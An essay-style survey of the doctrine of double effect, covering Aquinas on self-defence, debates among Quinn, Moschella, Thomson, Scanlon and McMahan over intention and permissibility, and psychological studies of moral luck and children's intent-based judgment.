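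Aquinas discussed intention in an article on killing in self-defence, which CCEL has online as *Whether it is lawful to kill a man in self-defense*. The first objection comes from Augustine, who did not think that one may kill a man to avoid being killed by him, unless one is a soldier or holds public office. Aquinas replied that "nothing hinders one act from having two effects". Defending oneself may both save one's own life and kill the attacker, and it is lawful if one intends only to save one's life and uses no more force than that requires. A man who uses more violence than he needs acts unlawfully even if he means only to survive. The USCCB's *Catechism of the Catholic Church*, the US bishops' edition of the Church's official teaching, still quotes Aquinas on self-defence, including his remark that people are bound to take more care of their own lives than of another's.

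Aquinas's view is less clear when a man can survive only by striking a blow he knows will kill. Germain Grisez and John Finnis, two modern Catholic philosophers, take the article to mean that even this death can be outside the man's intention. The Virtue Blog's *Aquinas, self defense, and the new natural law* (2016) argues that they misread it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on double effect mentions a more modest reading, that Aquinas was forbidding people to let the aim of killing guide how hard they fight, since someone with that aim will be more vicious than defence requires. Aquinas also allowed public officials to kill intentionally for the common good. Grisez thought this was inconsistent with the rest of Aquinas's theory, and perhaps a concession to the opinions of his day.

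### The conditions of double effect

Later theologians developed the article into a general doctrine, under which an act with both a good and a bad effect is permissible only if it meets four conditions. Joseph Mangan gave a standard statement of them in 1949. The table paraphrases his conditions and applies them to a woman who fights off an attacker and to a doctor who gives a dying patient morphine, expecting it to shorten his life.

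| Condition | Self-defence | Pain relief |
|---|---|---|
| The act is good in itself, or at least indifferent | Repelling an attack is acceptable | Giving a painkiller is acceptable |
| The agent intends the good effect and not the bad one | She wants to stop the attack, and would be satisfied if the blow only stunned him | She wants to stop the pain, and would be glad if he lived longer |
| The bad effect does not produce the good one | The blow stops him whether or not he later dies of it | The drug relieves the pain before he dies |
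| There is a proportionately grave reason for allowing the bad effect | Her life is in danger and less force would not save it | He is near death and in severe pain, and nothing safer works |

According to Murphy, critics neglect the first condition more often than the others. He takes "the act itself" to mean a type of act, such as giving medicine or torturing someone, but he thinks critics take it to mean a bodily movement, such as pressing a syringe, which is neither good nor bad. The doctrine can help a person decide about acts with both good and bad results, but she must already believe that certain types of act are wrong, because the doctrine does not establish this.

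The second and third conditions rule out some acts with kind aims as well as cruel ones. A doctor who kills her patient because death is the only way to end his pain has a kind final aim, and may be very sorry about it, but she fails both conditions because she has chosen his death as a means. In the seventeenth century Blaise Pascal satirised priests who excused almost anything by directing the sinner's attention to a respectable goal. A version of double effect that was based only on final aims would deserve the same satire. Anscombe thought it nonsense to claim not to intend the means one has chosen.

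The requirement of proportion rules out many side effects that nobody intends. A doctor may not treat kidney stones or the pain of childbirth with potentially lethal doses of opiates, even if she sincerely hopes the patient will survive. The fourth condition leaves out some things that seem to matter, such as whether the dying patient agreed to the drug. The just war theorist Michael Walzer added that agents must try to reduce the harm they foresee, even if they have to accept some risk or loss themselves.

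Moschella thinks a side effect is proportionate if accepting it breaks no other moral rule, and the rule that most often applies is fairness. Suppose an air force wants to bomb a small, unimportant munitions factory in a crowded city. Its commanders should ask whether they would still bomb it if their own captured soldiers were held next door. If not, bombing it would be unfair to the people who live there. Proportion is often taken to mean instead that the good must outweigh the harm, which would bring a consequentialist calculation back into the doctrine. Moschella rejects this reading because she thinks goods such as life, knowledge and friendship have no common measure.

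The morphine example has a factual problem. Specialists in palliative care agree that opioids rarely depress breathing dangerously when doctors use them properly, and a large review by Nigel Sykes and Andrew Thorns in 2003 found no good evidence that the drugs hasten death. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry concludes that double effect has no part in justifying ordinary pain relief, and that the example may make doctors afraid to treat pain. A more realistic case is terminal sedation, in which doctors make a patient unconscious because nothing else relieves his suffering. If they also withhold food and fluids, he may die sooner. In 1997, some US Supreme Court justices defended the practice by appealing to double effect. But if doctors must minimize the harm, the doctrine does not explain why they may withhold fluids from someone who would otherwise live for weeks.

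### Why intending might be worse than foreseeing

The four conditions do not explain why it should matter so much whether a death is intended or only foreseen. In 1989 Warren Quinn, an American philosopher, gave an answer that requires neither religious belief nor absolute prohibitions. He replaced the usual distinction with one between direct and indirect agency. In direct agency, the agent deliberately involves people in something because their involvement serves her purpose, and they suffer harm at least partly as a result. All other harmful agency is indirect.

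The standard illustration is a runaway trolley that will kill five people on the track. A bystander could stop it by pushing a large man in front of it or, in another version, divert it to a side track where it will kill one person. If she pushes the man, she uses him, since his body stops the trolley. The person on the side track is of no use to her, since her plan would work just as well if he were not there. Quinn thought that people have a special claim not to be made to serve others' purposes without their consent, though a good enough reason could override it. This idea is close to Kant's rule against treating people merely as means.

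This may not comfort the person on the side track much. He can object that the bystander gave his life no weight at all, which is no better than giving it some value as an obstacle. Quinn can accept that this person has a complaint. He needs to claim only that the man who is pushed has a further one, which seems plausible.

Moschella's defence is part of new natural law theory, which Grisez, Finnis and Joseph Boyle developed from Aquinas. The theory starts from a list of basic human goods that are worth pursuing for their own sake, including life, knowledge and friendship. Acting morally means pursuing some of these goods without choosing to damage any of them. A researcher who infects people with a deadly disease to study it is pursuing knowledge, but he has chosen to damage life and health, which is always wrong under the theory. Moschella gives three reasons why this absolute prohibition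 should apply only to intended damage.

Moschella first argues that what people choose shapes their character in a way that side effects do not. Choosing something means treating it as good and counting its absence as failure. This holds even for a spy who, with great regret, kills his girlfriend because she has found out who he is. In Grisez's words, he accepts "the identity of killer". This is convincing about the spy, but side effects can surely shape character too. A factory owner who accepts every year that his smoke will kill a few of his neighbours, because filters are expensive, becomes callous without ever aiming at a death. Moschella could condemn him for unfairness, but she could not say that accepting these deaths leaves his character unchanged.

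Moschella's second reason is that people fully control what they intend, whereas the results of their acts also depend on outside causes and other people. So the strictest rules should govern intentions. This explains why a rule should apply to the will instead of to results, as Abelard also thought, but it gives less reason to distinguish intending from foreseeing. The factory owner cannot control where the wind blows his smoke, but he fully controls whether to keep running the factory when he knows what it does.

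Moschella's third reason is that nobody can avoid damaging basic goods as a side effect. When she turns down dinner with friends to work on her paper, she slightly damages the friendship. Nobody could obey a rule against all such damage, so an absolute rule can forbid only intended damage. This argument works well against a ban on every harmful side effect, but people could obey a narrower ban, though it might be unattractive. For example, someone could refuse ever to do anything she knew would kill a bystander, at least if failing to rescue people does not count as killing them. Moschella's three reasons are therefore most persuasive to someone who already accepts absolute prohibitions and wants to know how far they extend.

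### The closeness problem

Both the doctrine and its defences depend on being able to say what an agent intends. For Moschella, a result is a side effect unless the agent's plan needs it, even if the agent is certain of the result and cannot separate it from what she does. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade intends to save his comrades by absorbing the blast, but he does not intend to die, because his plan would still succeed if he survived.

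That seems a fair description of the soldier, but the same reasoning can excuse almost anyone. In 1967 the British philosopher Philippa Foot imagined cavers trapped behind a fat man who is stuck in the only way out. If they blew him up with a stick of dynamite, they could say that they intended only to blow him to pieces and that his death was an unfortunate side effect. Foot thought this absurd. The surgeon in Bennett's case could say that he needed only to make the child's skull narrower, and the terror bomber could say that he only needed the enemy to believe the civilians were dead. Even the doctor who gives a lethal injection to end her patient's pain could say that she only wanted him never to wake up. Philosophers call this the closeness problem, because the death is so close to what the agent admits to intending that the distinction looks like a trick. It resembles the borrower's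 trick with his maxim, except that these agents may be describing their plans accurately.

Foot herself suggested that some harms are too close to what the agent aims at to count as merely foreseen, but it is hard to say how close a harm must be. If being certain to follow is enough, then the death on the side track is intended too, and the doctrine no longer permits the cases it was meant to permit. If the harm must be logically inseparable from the aim, very few harms will qualify, since a man could conceivably survive even an explosion.

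Quinn's distinction applies whether or not the cavers intend the man's death, because they certainly intend to do something to him for their own benefit, and it kills him. But the distinction covers too much. Someone who strikes an attacker also intends to do something to him for her own benefit, so self-defence counts as direct agency, as does the soldier's sacrifice. In response, Quinn treated removing a person who is in the way as less serious than profiting from his presence. This makes self-defence easier to justify, but it also makes it easier to justify killing the man in the cave, because he is in the cavers' way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry suggests that self-defence may need a different justification. Perhaps it does, but then the idea would no longer justify the case for which Aquinas introduced it.

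Murphy's reading of the first condition offers another solution. He draws on Anscombe's distinction between doing something intentionally and doing it with a further intention. The cavers blow a man up intentionally, and they do it with the intention of escaping. If blowing up an innocent man is a wrong type of act, they fail the first condition however they describe their plan. But they could call the same act "clearing the exit", so Murphy must explain which description determines the act's type. He also needs an independent account of which types are wrong, and with that account there is less need for double effect.

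Moschella accepts the narrow reading. She agrees that someone who pushes the large man in front of the trolley does not intend his death, and says that pushing him is wrong because it is unfair to force him to save the others, though he would be a hero if he jumped of his own accord. Her position is consistent and gives the right verdicts, but it means that the difference between intending and foreseeing a death does not explain the example that people most often use to illustrate it. Shelly Kagan, a critic of double effect, argued against the narrow reading. He said that if somebody shoved the soldier onto the grenade, we would say that person intended to harm him, so we should say that the soldier who jumps intends the same harm to himself.

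The narrow reading has also divided Catholic philosophers over the surgeon. Finnis, Grisez and Boyle argued, against traditional teaching, that he need not intend the child's death. On their account, the absolute prohibition on intentional killing does not settle whether he may operate.

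## Whether a bad intention can make a permitted act wrong

Even if the closeness problem were solved and nobody disputed what an agent intends, philosophers would still disagree about whether her intention can affect what she may do. The usual test compares the two bombers, but in most versions they attack different targets, which could itself explain why people judge them differently. McMahan (2009), in *Intention, Permissibility, Terrorism, and War*, makes their raids identical. Both pilots are fighting a just war and bomb a military facility next to a children's hospital. They make the same movements, kill the same children and win the war. The tactical bomber wants to destroy the facility, while the terror bomber wants to kill the children to frighten the enemy into surrender. The terror bomber aims at the facility only because blowing it up is the best way to demolish the hospital.

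Under the doctrine of double effect, the terror bomber may not carry out the raid even if the military gain is large enough to justify the same raid by the tactical bomber. McMahan agrees, though he thought that by 2009 this was probably a minority view among moral philosophers. While he was an editor of the journal *Ethics*, he saw junior philosophers dismiss the doctrine in a footnote.

### The pilot who asks for advice

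The best-known objection comes from *Self-Defense* (1991), by the American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson. A pilot has orders to bomb a town that contains a munitions factory and a children's hospital, and he asks whether he may. A believer in double effect apparently has to reply that it depends on what he would intend. Thomson called this a "queer performance", because the pilot would have to decide by "looking inward" when the things he needs to think about, such as the factory, the hospital and the course of the war, are all outside him.

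Her second example is Alfred, who wants his dying wife to die sooner. He buys what he thinks is poison, but it is actually the only cure for her illness. Thomson thought he plainly may give it to her, since she needs it to live. One could answer that Alfred may give it to her but may not give it to her *to kill her*. Thomson granted that this could be true, though it would be an odd thing to tell him. But if Alfred gives it to her at all, he will be giving it to her to kill her. Some philosophers think that if doing one thing would mean doing a second, forbidden thing, then the first is forbidden too. If giving it to her to kill her is forbidden, this principle implies that Alfred must withhold the cure. Thomson doubted the principle, but said that anyone who accepts it must also accept that Alfred may give his wife the cure even if he intends to kill her.

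She concluded that a person's intention in doing something is irrelevant to whether he may do it. She based this on the broader claim that whether he would be at fault for doing it is also irrelevant. A person can do something wrong without being at fault, as Grace arguably does in the accident, and Alfred can be gravely at fault for doing something he is permitted to do. Mill also separated the act from the worth of the agent, although he counted intention as part of the act.

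McMahan thinks Alfred is a poor test because he has a false belief about the drug as well as a bad intention. If Alfred loved his wife and reasonably believed the drug was poison, it would be just as hard to say whether he may give it to her. As with Jill and her three drugs, the answer depends on whether one judges by the facts, by the evidence or by what the agent believes. A fair test needs someone who knows what his act will do, as both pilots do.

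McMahan agrees that a conscientious pilot asking for advice would not inspect his own intentions, since he usually has no settled intention until he has worked out whether he may bomb. But the terror bomber already has his reason, and he can sensibly ask whether he may drop the bombs *for that reason*. The answer is no if terrorising the enemy cannot justify killing children, and McMahan expects Thomson to agree that it cannot.

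This shows that the question is not absurd, but Thomson may not have agreed about the answer. She suspected that terror bombing is wrong mainly because it is hardly ever necessary for a legitimate purpose, which is equally a reason against unnecessary tactical bombing. A pilot who learns that he may not bomb for a certain reason still doesn't know whether he may bomb. To conclude that he may not, McMahan has to claim that acting for a forbidden reason makes the act itself impermissible, which Thomson denied.

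### Deciding and assessing

In *Intention and Permissibility*, a symposium with Jonathan Dancy, Scanlon tried to explain why intention seems to matter if it does not. He distinguished using a moral principle to decide what to do from using it afterwards to assess how someone decided. If a man breaks a promise for profit, it is natural to say afterwards that he acted wrongly because he was greedy. But if he had asked beforehand why he shouldn't break it, the answer would have been that he had promised.

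Scanlon applies this to war, where he assumes that deadly force is permissible only if it serves a military objective, the attackers take care to spare civilians, and the expected deaths are proportionate to the objective. A raid on a hospital with nothing military nearby fails this test whatever the pilot intends. If a raid on a munitions factory passes the test, it is still permissible when the deaths also demoralise the country. Both of McMahan's pilots may therefore bomb. Scanlon thinks people notice that a terror bomber counts civilian deaths as a reason for his raid, and mistake this flaw in his reasoning for what makes the raid wrong.

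A pair of cases by Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen, which Wołk (2025) describes in *Thomas M. Scanlon's Critique of the Doctrine of Double Effect*, provides some evidence against this diagnosis. An altruistic terror bomber would make money from his raid but ignores this, and bombs only to end the war and keep the total number of civilian deaths down. A selfish tactical bomber attacks an ammunition factory with no concern for civilians. The selfish pilot's reasoning seems worse, so someone who confused the quality of a pilot's reasoning with the permissibility of his raid should object more to the selfish pilot's raid. A believer in double effect objects more to the altruist's raid, so even if the believer is mistaken, the mistake is not the one Scanlon describes.

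McMahan also asks how Scanlon can condemn terrorism without appealing to intention. If intended and foreseen killings are equally bad, one can consistently allow terror bombing whenever it is as effective and proportionate as tactical bombing. Bennett accepted that what the terror bomber does may be all right, if the bomber takes the harm to civilians into account and looks for less deadly alternatives. One can also consistently condemn both kinds of bombing, but in practice this means pacifism, because almost every modern war kills many bystanders.

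Scanlon wants neither result, so his account depends on the special status of a military objective. Moschella objects that he never explains why an air force may kill bystanders to destroy a factory but may not kill them to bring about a quick surrender. McMahan develops the objection with a third pilot, the "eliminationist" bomber. The enemy government holds regular referendums and surrenders automatically if support for the war falls below a certain level. The pilot bombs a district full of the war's supporters, who are innocent civilians, and their deaths end the war at once. Since a military advantage justifies killing only because it helps a just cause succeed, McMahan asks why killing should be worse when it helps the cause directly.

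Scanlon could use an idea from his discussion of medical cases. He argues that a doctor may not withhold a drug from a patient so that the patient's organs can save five others, because people have a special authority over their own bodies. If others could claim a benefit from his death, his body would be a resource for them. Scanlon considers a general rule that the advantages others get from someone's death cannot justify killing him, except in cases such as self-defence. This rule would forbid the eliminationist's raid, since everything it achieves comes from the deaths. It would allow McMahan's terror bomber to attack the facility, since destroying the facility is enough to justify the raid even if nobody is frightened. The rule doesn't mention intention, but it gives the same verdicts as double effect on every raid discussed so far except the one McMahan designed to be identical to the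 tactical bomber's.

Scanlon hesitated to adopt the rule because of Thomson's Loop case, a version of the trolley case in which the side track loops back to the five people. Diverting the trolley saves them only because it hits one man on the loop and stops. Thomson and Scanlon both think the bystander may divert it, since an extra stretch of track can hardly make that wrong. The rule would forbid diverting it, because the benefit comes from hitting the man.

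McMahan has never shared their intuition. He asks what the bystander should do if, after turning the trolley, she finds that she can free the man in time. In the standard case she obviously has to free him, but in the loop she needs his body to stop the trolley. McMahan thinks leaving him there seems much like pushing a man onto the track. If he is right, his argument also helps Scanlon, because it removes the main counterexample to a rule that could replace double effect.

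Scanlon's further argument, which is weaker, is that only things an agent can choose can be permissible or impermissible, and that people cannot choose what to see as a reason. In his example, a woman rescues a man she hates, only because his death would make his heir, her political opponent, richer. She may surely save him. McMahan replies that defenders of intention can agree, because they forbid only *wrongful* reasons, and wanting an opponent to have less money is not wrongful. He also describes someone who could easily save a stranger but is indifferent to her need, which is his only reason to help. If he cannot choose to see her need as a reason, then on Scanlon's view he cannot choose to save her, and it would follow that he may let her die. McMahan thinks it is enough that people can reconsider and come to see what matters. Lillehammer finds a similar problem with means. People choose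 their means by judging that they have enough reason to use them, so if such judgments are not free choices, hardly any deliberate act could be impermissible.

### What the victims can object to

In *Failures of Just War Theory* (2004), Frances Kamm criticised the ban on intending harm and considered cases in which terror bombing would be permissible. In a 2008 article that McMahan quotes, she argued that the terror bomber's victims can resent his reasons but have no right that he refrain merely so that his wrong intention does not lead to the bombing. If a tactical bomber may carry out the same raid, they cannot object to the terror bomber doing so on any ground that affects them.

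Kershnar and Kelly, in *The Right-Based Criticism of the Doctrine of Double Effect*, go further and argue that if people have stringent moral rights, the doctrine is either false or unimportant. Moschella replies that the absolute rights in her theory are rights against *intended* harm, so rights and double effect cannot conflict. Her reply is consistent, but it will not persuade someone who doubts that rights depend on intentions.

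McMahan answers Kamm with a case he calls the Altruistic Killer. An enemy is about to murder an innocent man. A woman could save him by shooting the enemy, but her only gun recoils so violently that firing it would break several of her bones. McMahan assumes that, because of this injury, she is permitted not to help. She would normally accept such an injury to save a life, but this time she decides to let the man die because surgeons could then use his organs to save several other people. She then realises that the enemy might damage the organs, so she shoots the innocent man in the head herself, which breaks her bones.

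The man would have died at about the same time anyway. Kamm's reasoning seems to imply that he cannot point to anything affecting him as a reason for the woman not to shoot. Yet most people would say she must not kill him, even though she may let him die. Kamm and Thomson both accept that killing is often worse than letting die. McMahan argues that they must therefore allow a fact about the agent to make an act impermissible even when the victim is no worse off. If it can matter that the woman kills the man instead of letting his enemy do it, it can also matter that a pilot kills people as a means instead of as a side effect.

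The parallel is flawed as it stands, because the woman's excuse for not saving the man was the injury to herself, and she accepts the same injury in order to kill him. He can complain that she could have shot his enemy instead and suffered the same broken bones. That complaint is about what happens to him. The terror bomber's victims have no such complaint, because the other pilot's raid would have killed them too. McMahan could repair the case by giving the woman a second, lighter pistol that can reach the man but not his enemy. Saving him would still break her bones and killing him would not injure her, but it would still seem wrong to shoot him.

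It is also unclear why the killing seems wrong. McMahan discusses Bernard Williams's case of a soldier who is about to execute twenty villagers but offers to free nineteen if a passing traveller shoots one. Most people think the traveller may do it, since the one he shoots would have died anyway. McMahan suggests that the woman's act differs because she could save the man and instead uses his death to benefit others. If he is right, his example relies partly on the idea of using someone, which is close to what is in dispute. Scanlon could say the killing is wrong because the man has authority over his own body, without referring to the woman's intention.

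Even the repaired case answers only part of the objection. It shows that people can have a claim not to be treated in certain ways even when the treatment leaves them no worse off. But a pilot's private aim, unlike being shot, is not something that happens to anyone on the ground. The woman can also tell killing from letting die without examining her own intentions, because only killing involves firing at the man, whereas the two pilots do the same thing to the same people. Thomson's objection therefore still stands, although Kamm needs to say more about which facts "affect" a victim.

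On McMahan's view, other people may sometimes help bring about an act that the agent's intention makes impermissible. Suppose a commander can send either an incompetent tactical bomber, who would probably be shot down, or a skilled pilot who would bomb only to cause terror. McMahan thinks the commander may send the skilled pilot, even though that pilot would be acting impermissibly. He also thinks that outsiders should encourage Alfred to give his wife the supposed poison, at least if the drug is so rare and expensive that they cannot simply demand it. He argues that people are responsible mainly for their own intentions and that preventing harm matters far more than preventing wrongdoing, so he would rather save 101 people from accidental falls than 100 people from murder.

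Thomson and McMahan could therefore approve the same raids, at least where the tactical bomber's raid is justified. But they disagree about what the pilot should be told if he cannot stop wanting the children dead. McMahan's view seems to require him to refuse the mission, while Thomson's allows him to fly it.

### Whether the examples are fair

Defenders of the doctrine of double effect rely on four favourite pairs of examples. In *The Secret to the Success of the Doctrine of Double Effect* (2018), Uwe Steinhoff argues that the cases in each pair differ in more than intention, so if people judge them differently, nobody can tell whether intention is the reason. He argues that pairs that differ only in intention count against the doctrine. In one such pair, a private person pursuing a just cause throws a grenade in front of a pedestrian, intending the pedestrian's death in the first case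 and only foreseeing it in the second. Steinhoff sees no difference in how justifiable the two acts are.

Moschella answered him in 2023. She points out that Steinhoff doesn't say what the just cause is, or why the man cannot warn the pedestrian and wait. Readers may therefore think both throws are wrong, in which case the example doesn't show whether intention matters. She replies similarly to Steinhoff's example of two arsonists, which he takes from Alexander Sarch. One is paid to burn down a building and knows that someone inside will die, and the other is paid to kill that person by burning it down. Moschella agrees that they are equally culpable, because the first man's fee doesn't justify the death he foresees. Her reply seems right. Double effect concerns harms that a person may sometimes accept, so a fair test must start with an act that is permissible when the agent has a good intention.

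Moschella offers her own pair of cases that meets this condition. A bystander can divert a trolley from five people to one, a politician whose policies he thinks are harmful. In one version, he diverts it only to save the five. In the other, he also intends the politician's death, to end her policies. Moschella thinks the first act is right and the second wrong. She asks readers who disagree to imagine the bystander explaining himself to the politician's widower, since he could honestly say that politics had nothing to do with it only in the first version.

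The widower would surely care about this, but he might be judging the bystander rather than the act. The five people on the track also need the bystander to divert the trolley, just as Alfred's wife needs the drug. Moschella can say that the bystander ought to divert it solely to save them, and Thomson can answer that they need him to divert it whatever he is thinking. The example is fairer than the ones Steinhoff criticised, but it doesn't settle the disagreement.

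In *Wild Goose Chase* (2018), Steinhoff also attacks Quinn's idea that an agent who harms people as a means takes a special attitude towards them. In his example, a villain will kill ten children unless Steinhoff slaps the innocent man beside him. In a variant, the villain demands only a slapping movement, and the man's face is in the way. Hitting the man is a means in the first case and a side effect in the second, but Steinhoff says he could regret it and apologise equally in both. This is a good reason to doubt that using someone always involves treating him as existing for one's own purposes. It is weaker evidence that harm as a means and harm as a side effect need the same justification, because saving ten children would justify a slap on almost any view. Quinn claimed only that harming someone as a means requires a stronger reason, and that would change the verdict only where the reasons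 for and against are more evenly balanced.

### Blame and the meaning of an act

Both sides can accept that intention affects blame. Thomson insisted that Alfred is gravely at fault, and Scanlon can severely criticise the terror bomber for what the bomber counts as a reason. Scanlon also says that an agent's reasons affect an act's *meaning*, which is the significance, for the agent and others, of her willingness to do it for those reasons. Wołk argues that Scanlon's division between permissibility, meaning and blame is worth keeping even if Scanlon's criticism of double effect fails.

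Scanlon allows that intention sometimes affects permissibility indirectly. A woman tells a close friend about her plans to run for office, not knowing that the friend intends to run for the same post. The friend ought to stop the conversation. For Scanlon, the basic wrong is letting someone confide under a false assumption, and the friend's intention matters because it makes the assumption false. Intentions can also help predict what someone will do next. If the hospital were empty on the day of the raid, the terror bomber would have a reason to wait until the children came back.

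Lillehammer thinks that some intentions matter more directly. Suppose a man and his friend are with the friend's companions, and the man tells them that judges threw the friend out of the first round of a talent contest, only to humiliate him. The intention is part of what makes this an act of humiliation, and describing it that way seems enough to explain why it is wrong. Lillehammer also imagines a pilot who kills civilians simply to exterminate them. Someone could think that killing as a means is no worse than killing as a side effect and still think it impermissible to pursue a harm for its own sake.

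McMahan concedes that if he were designing morality from scratch, he might not think to make permissibility depend on intention. He defends the idea because it gives a simple explanation of many firm beliefs, including the belief that terrorism is worse than a just war that kills as many people. But these beliefs could partly reflect how people judge the terrorists themselves, and Scanlon notes that Bennett doubted how much even that judgment depends on whether the deaths are a means or a side effect. A doctor who gives a fatal painkiller out of hatred is worse than one who gives it out of pity, but they differ in their ultimate aims. If a terror bomber grieves for the children he kills as a means, and a tactical bomber never thinks about the children he kills as a side effect, it is far from obvious that the terror bomber is the worse man.

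## Accidents, failed attempts and moral luck

Sally has had too much to drink but drives home anyway. A child stumbles in front of her car and dies. John has drunk just as much and also drives home, and nothing happens. Kneer and Machery, in *No luck for moral luck*, use these equally careless drivers to introduce a puzzle that the American philosopher Thomas Nagel made famous in the 1970s. It consists of three claims that all seem plausible but cannot all be true:

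1. We should judge people only for what they control.
2. How an act turns out is partly outside the agent's control.
3. How an act turns out can rightly affect how we judge the agent.

Philosophers speak of moral luck when people judge someone differently because of factors outside her control. Suppose Sally and John drive equally recklessly, but only Sally hits a child, because no child was in John's way. It is hard to deny that they differ only in luck, since John did nothing to keep children out of his way. So either Sally deserves no more blame than John, or luck can affect how much blame a person deserves.

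Abelard would reject the third claim, because he thought the deed adds nothing to a person's guilt. So would a consequentialist who judges by expected outcomes, since the two drives were equally dangerous. A believer in double effect can also condemn both drives equally, because neither driver aimed at harm and both took a serious risk for no good reason. A consequentialist who judges by actual outcomes rejects the first claim, at least about acts, and says that Sally's drive was worse than John's. Under Anscombe's rule about the consequences of bad actions, the first claim is false only for wrongdoers such as Sally, not for a sober and careful driver who hit the same child. Kant's remarks about the man who lies to a murderer suggest the same view.

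The conflict may also be less sharp than it looks, because blame is separate from liability. Sally and John could be equally to blame even if only Sally owes anything to a bereaved family. The law often goes much further and punishes people differently depending on the outcome. *Crime and punishment* (Cushman, 2008) describes two drunk drivers in Massachusetts. The one who hits a tree can expect a $250 fine, while the one who hits a girl faces between two and a half and fifteen years in prison.

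### Wrongness and punishment

Cushman tested which moral judgments the outcome affects. Volunteers on a website each read eight short stories. In one, Jenny is welding a piece of metal that her partner is holding. Different versions separately varied whether she wants to burn his hand, whether she believes the heat will reach it, and whether it does. Separate groups of 160 people rated how wrong her behaviour was, how permissible it was, how much blame she deserved, or how much punishment she deserved. The table gives the share of the variation in average ratings that each factor explained.

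| Judgment | What she believed | What she wanted | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongness | 62% | 21% | 3% |
| Permissibility | 63% | 21% | 3% |
| Blame | 50% | 13% | 22% |
| Punishment | 38% | 30% | 20% |

These figures depend partly on the stories, and a worse injury might have given the outcome a larger share. The difference between the rows is more informative. The outcome hardly affected judgments of wrongness and permissibility, but it accounted for about a fifth of the variation in blame and punishment. Belief also mattered more than desire. Cushman points out that it is wrong to serve a guest a cake you believe is poisoned, even if you wish him no harm, but hoping it is poisoned, without believing it, does not make serving it wrong.

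Cushman explains the pattern with a two-process model. In one process, people start from a harm and look for whoever caused it. In the other, they start from an act and consider the agent's state of mind. Judgments of wrongness depend mainly on the agent's state of mind, while judgments of blame and punishment depend on both processes, which can conflict.

In a further, harder test of the model, Jenny's partner again lets go of the metal in time, but then he picks up another hot piece and burns himself. Jenny acts exactly as before, but people gave her markedly less blame and punishment than when nobody was hurt. Cushman's explanation is that a burn makes people look for its cause, and they blame and punish Jenny less when they find that she didn't cause it. When there is no burn, they don't look for a cause, and they concentrate on what she was trying to do. Cushman had predicted this result,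 which is hard to explain if people combine cause and intention before they reach any verdict.

### Seeing both cases at once

Most experiments on moral luck show each participant only one ending of a story. But Nagel's puzzle is about comparing two people, so Kneer and Machery also let participants compare both endings. In their first story, Anna fills a bath, tells her two-year-old son to wait beside it, and leaves for five minutes to answer the phone. She returns to find him drowned. Beth does the same, but returns to find her son still standing where she left him.

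In one study 196 people read about either Anna or Beth, and in another 95 people read about both. The effect sizes below are Cohen's d, the gap between the two average ratings divided by the typical spread of the ratings. By convention 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

| Judgment | Effect of the death, reading one story | Effect of the death, reading both | Share of those reading both who rated the mothers equally |
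|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongness | 0.44 | 0.16 | 89% |
| Blame | 0.39 | 0.24 | 87% |
| Permissibility | 0.26 | 0.06 | 96% |
| Punishment | 0.79 | 0.47 | 64% |

A second story, about a toymaker who does not test his paint for lead, gave similar results. Of 320 people who read both endings, 89% judged the acts equally wrong, but only 55% wanted equal punishment. People who see two matching stories together may guess that the experimenter is checking their consistency, but many still chose unequal punishments.

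Kneer and Machery then asked why the outcome affects people who read only one story. In a study of 566 people, those who read about Anna did not think she knew or believed more about the danger than others thought Beth did. But they put the probability of an accident at 59% on average, against 47% for Beth, and agreed more strongly that Anna should have realised the danger. Statistical analysis suggested that this judgment of negligence, meaning a failure to notice a risk one should have noticed, explained much of the outcome's effect on judgments of wrongness. In the toymaker story, negligence and the estimated risk accounted for nearly all of the effect on wrongness and blame, but only part of the effect on punishment.

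It can be reasonable to infer carelessness from an accident. Suppose that careful drivers crash on one trip in a thousand and careless drivers on five, and that a driver is equally likely to be either kind. If she crashes, the probability that she was careless rises from 50% to 83%. If she gets home safely, it barely changes. But readers already know exactly what Anna did, and any evidence her son's death provides about the danger of leaving a toddler beside a bath applies equally to Beth. Kneer and Machery therefore attribute the difference mainly to hindsight bias, the tendency to think an event was more likely once it has happened. They add that this bias matters in everyday life, where people can seldom compare what happened with the other outcome.

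These results fit Cushman's account of wrongness and punishment but not his account of blame. In Kneer and Machery's studies, judgments of blame followed the same pattern as judgments of wrongness. This may be because Cushman asked how much "blame" someone deserved, whereas Kneer and Machery asked how "blameworthy" she was.

Nobes (2023) notes that researchers have typically varied only intention and outcome, as in the grid about Grace and the coffee, and have mostly left out negligence. Whether Grace was negligent depends on whether she had any reason to check the container. *They should have known better* reports two studies of judgments about a driver. Negligence strongly affected every judgment, and most participants gave severe punishment only if the driver was negligent and harm also followed.

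### Children and distracted adults

The idea that children begin by judging results goes back to Piaget's *The Moral Judgment of the Child* (1932). Young children told him that making a large ink stain by accident was worse than making a tiny one on purpose, and older children said the opposite. He thought that judging by intentions replaced judging by results as children learned to cooperate with one another instead of just obeying adults.

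Later work has confirmed that children shift from judging by outcomes towards judging by intentions, but not that one way of judging replaces the other. Cushman, Sheketoff and colleagues (2013), in *The development of intent-based moral judgment*, tested 293 children aged four to eight at a science museum in Boston. Each child heard about one accident and one failed attempt. In one pair of stories, a boy accidentally breaks his mother's mirror while throwing a ball towards the box where it belongs, and another boy tries to hit the mirror with a ball, which lands in the box instead. The children said whether each boy was naughty and whether he should be punished.

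In their first answers, 53% of the children asked about punishment would punish the accident, but only 34% of those asked about naughtiness called the child who caused it naughty. For failed attempts, 56% would punish the child and 77% called the child naughty. Children's judgments of naughtiness and punishment therefore differed in the same way as adults' judgments of wrongness and punishment. Four-year-olds did not show this difference, and it increased with age up to eight.

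Cushman and colleagues argue that children first acquire an idea of wrongness based on intention, which then restrains their wish to punish. The effect of question order supports this. When children were first asked whether a child who caused harm by accident was naughty, 30% wanted to punish him, compared with 52% when they were asked about punishment first. The order made almost no difference to their judgments of naughtiness. The evidence about age is weaker, because the study compared different children instead of following the same ones as they grew, and the researchers had to discard 28% of the four-year-olds' answers because the children had misunderstood the story.

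Even the youngest children mostly condemned a failed attempt if they heard that story first. They could count a bad intention against someone, but they found it harder to excuse someone for an innocent one. Kupfer, Fessler and colleagues (2026), in *Mental states*, suggest that this may reflect priorities as well as ability. Young children may think that people ought to be careful, and they are harsher about accidents caused by carelessness. People over about sixty also become harsher about accidents and more inclined to see negligence in them. *Negligence* points out that even younger adults' considered judgments depend less on intent than the traditional picture supposes.

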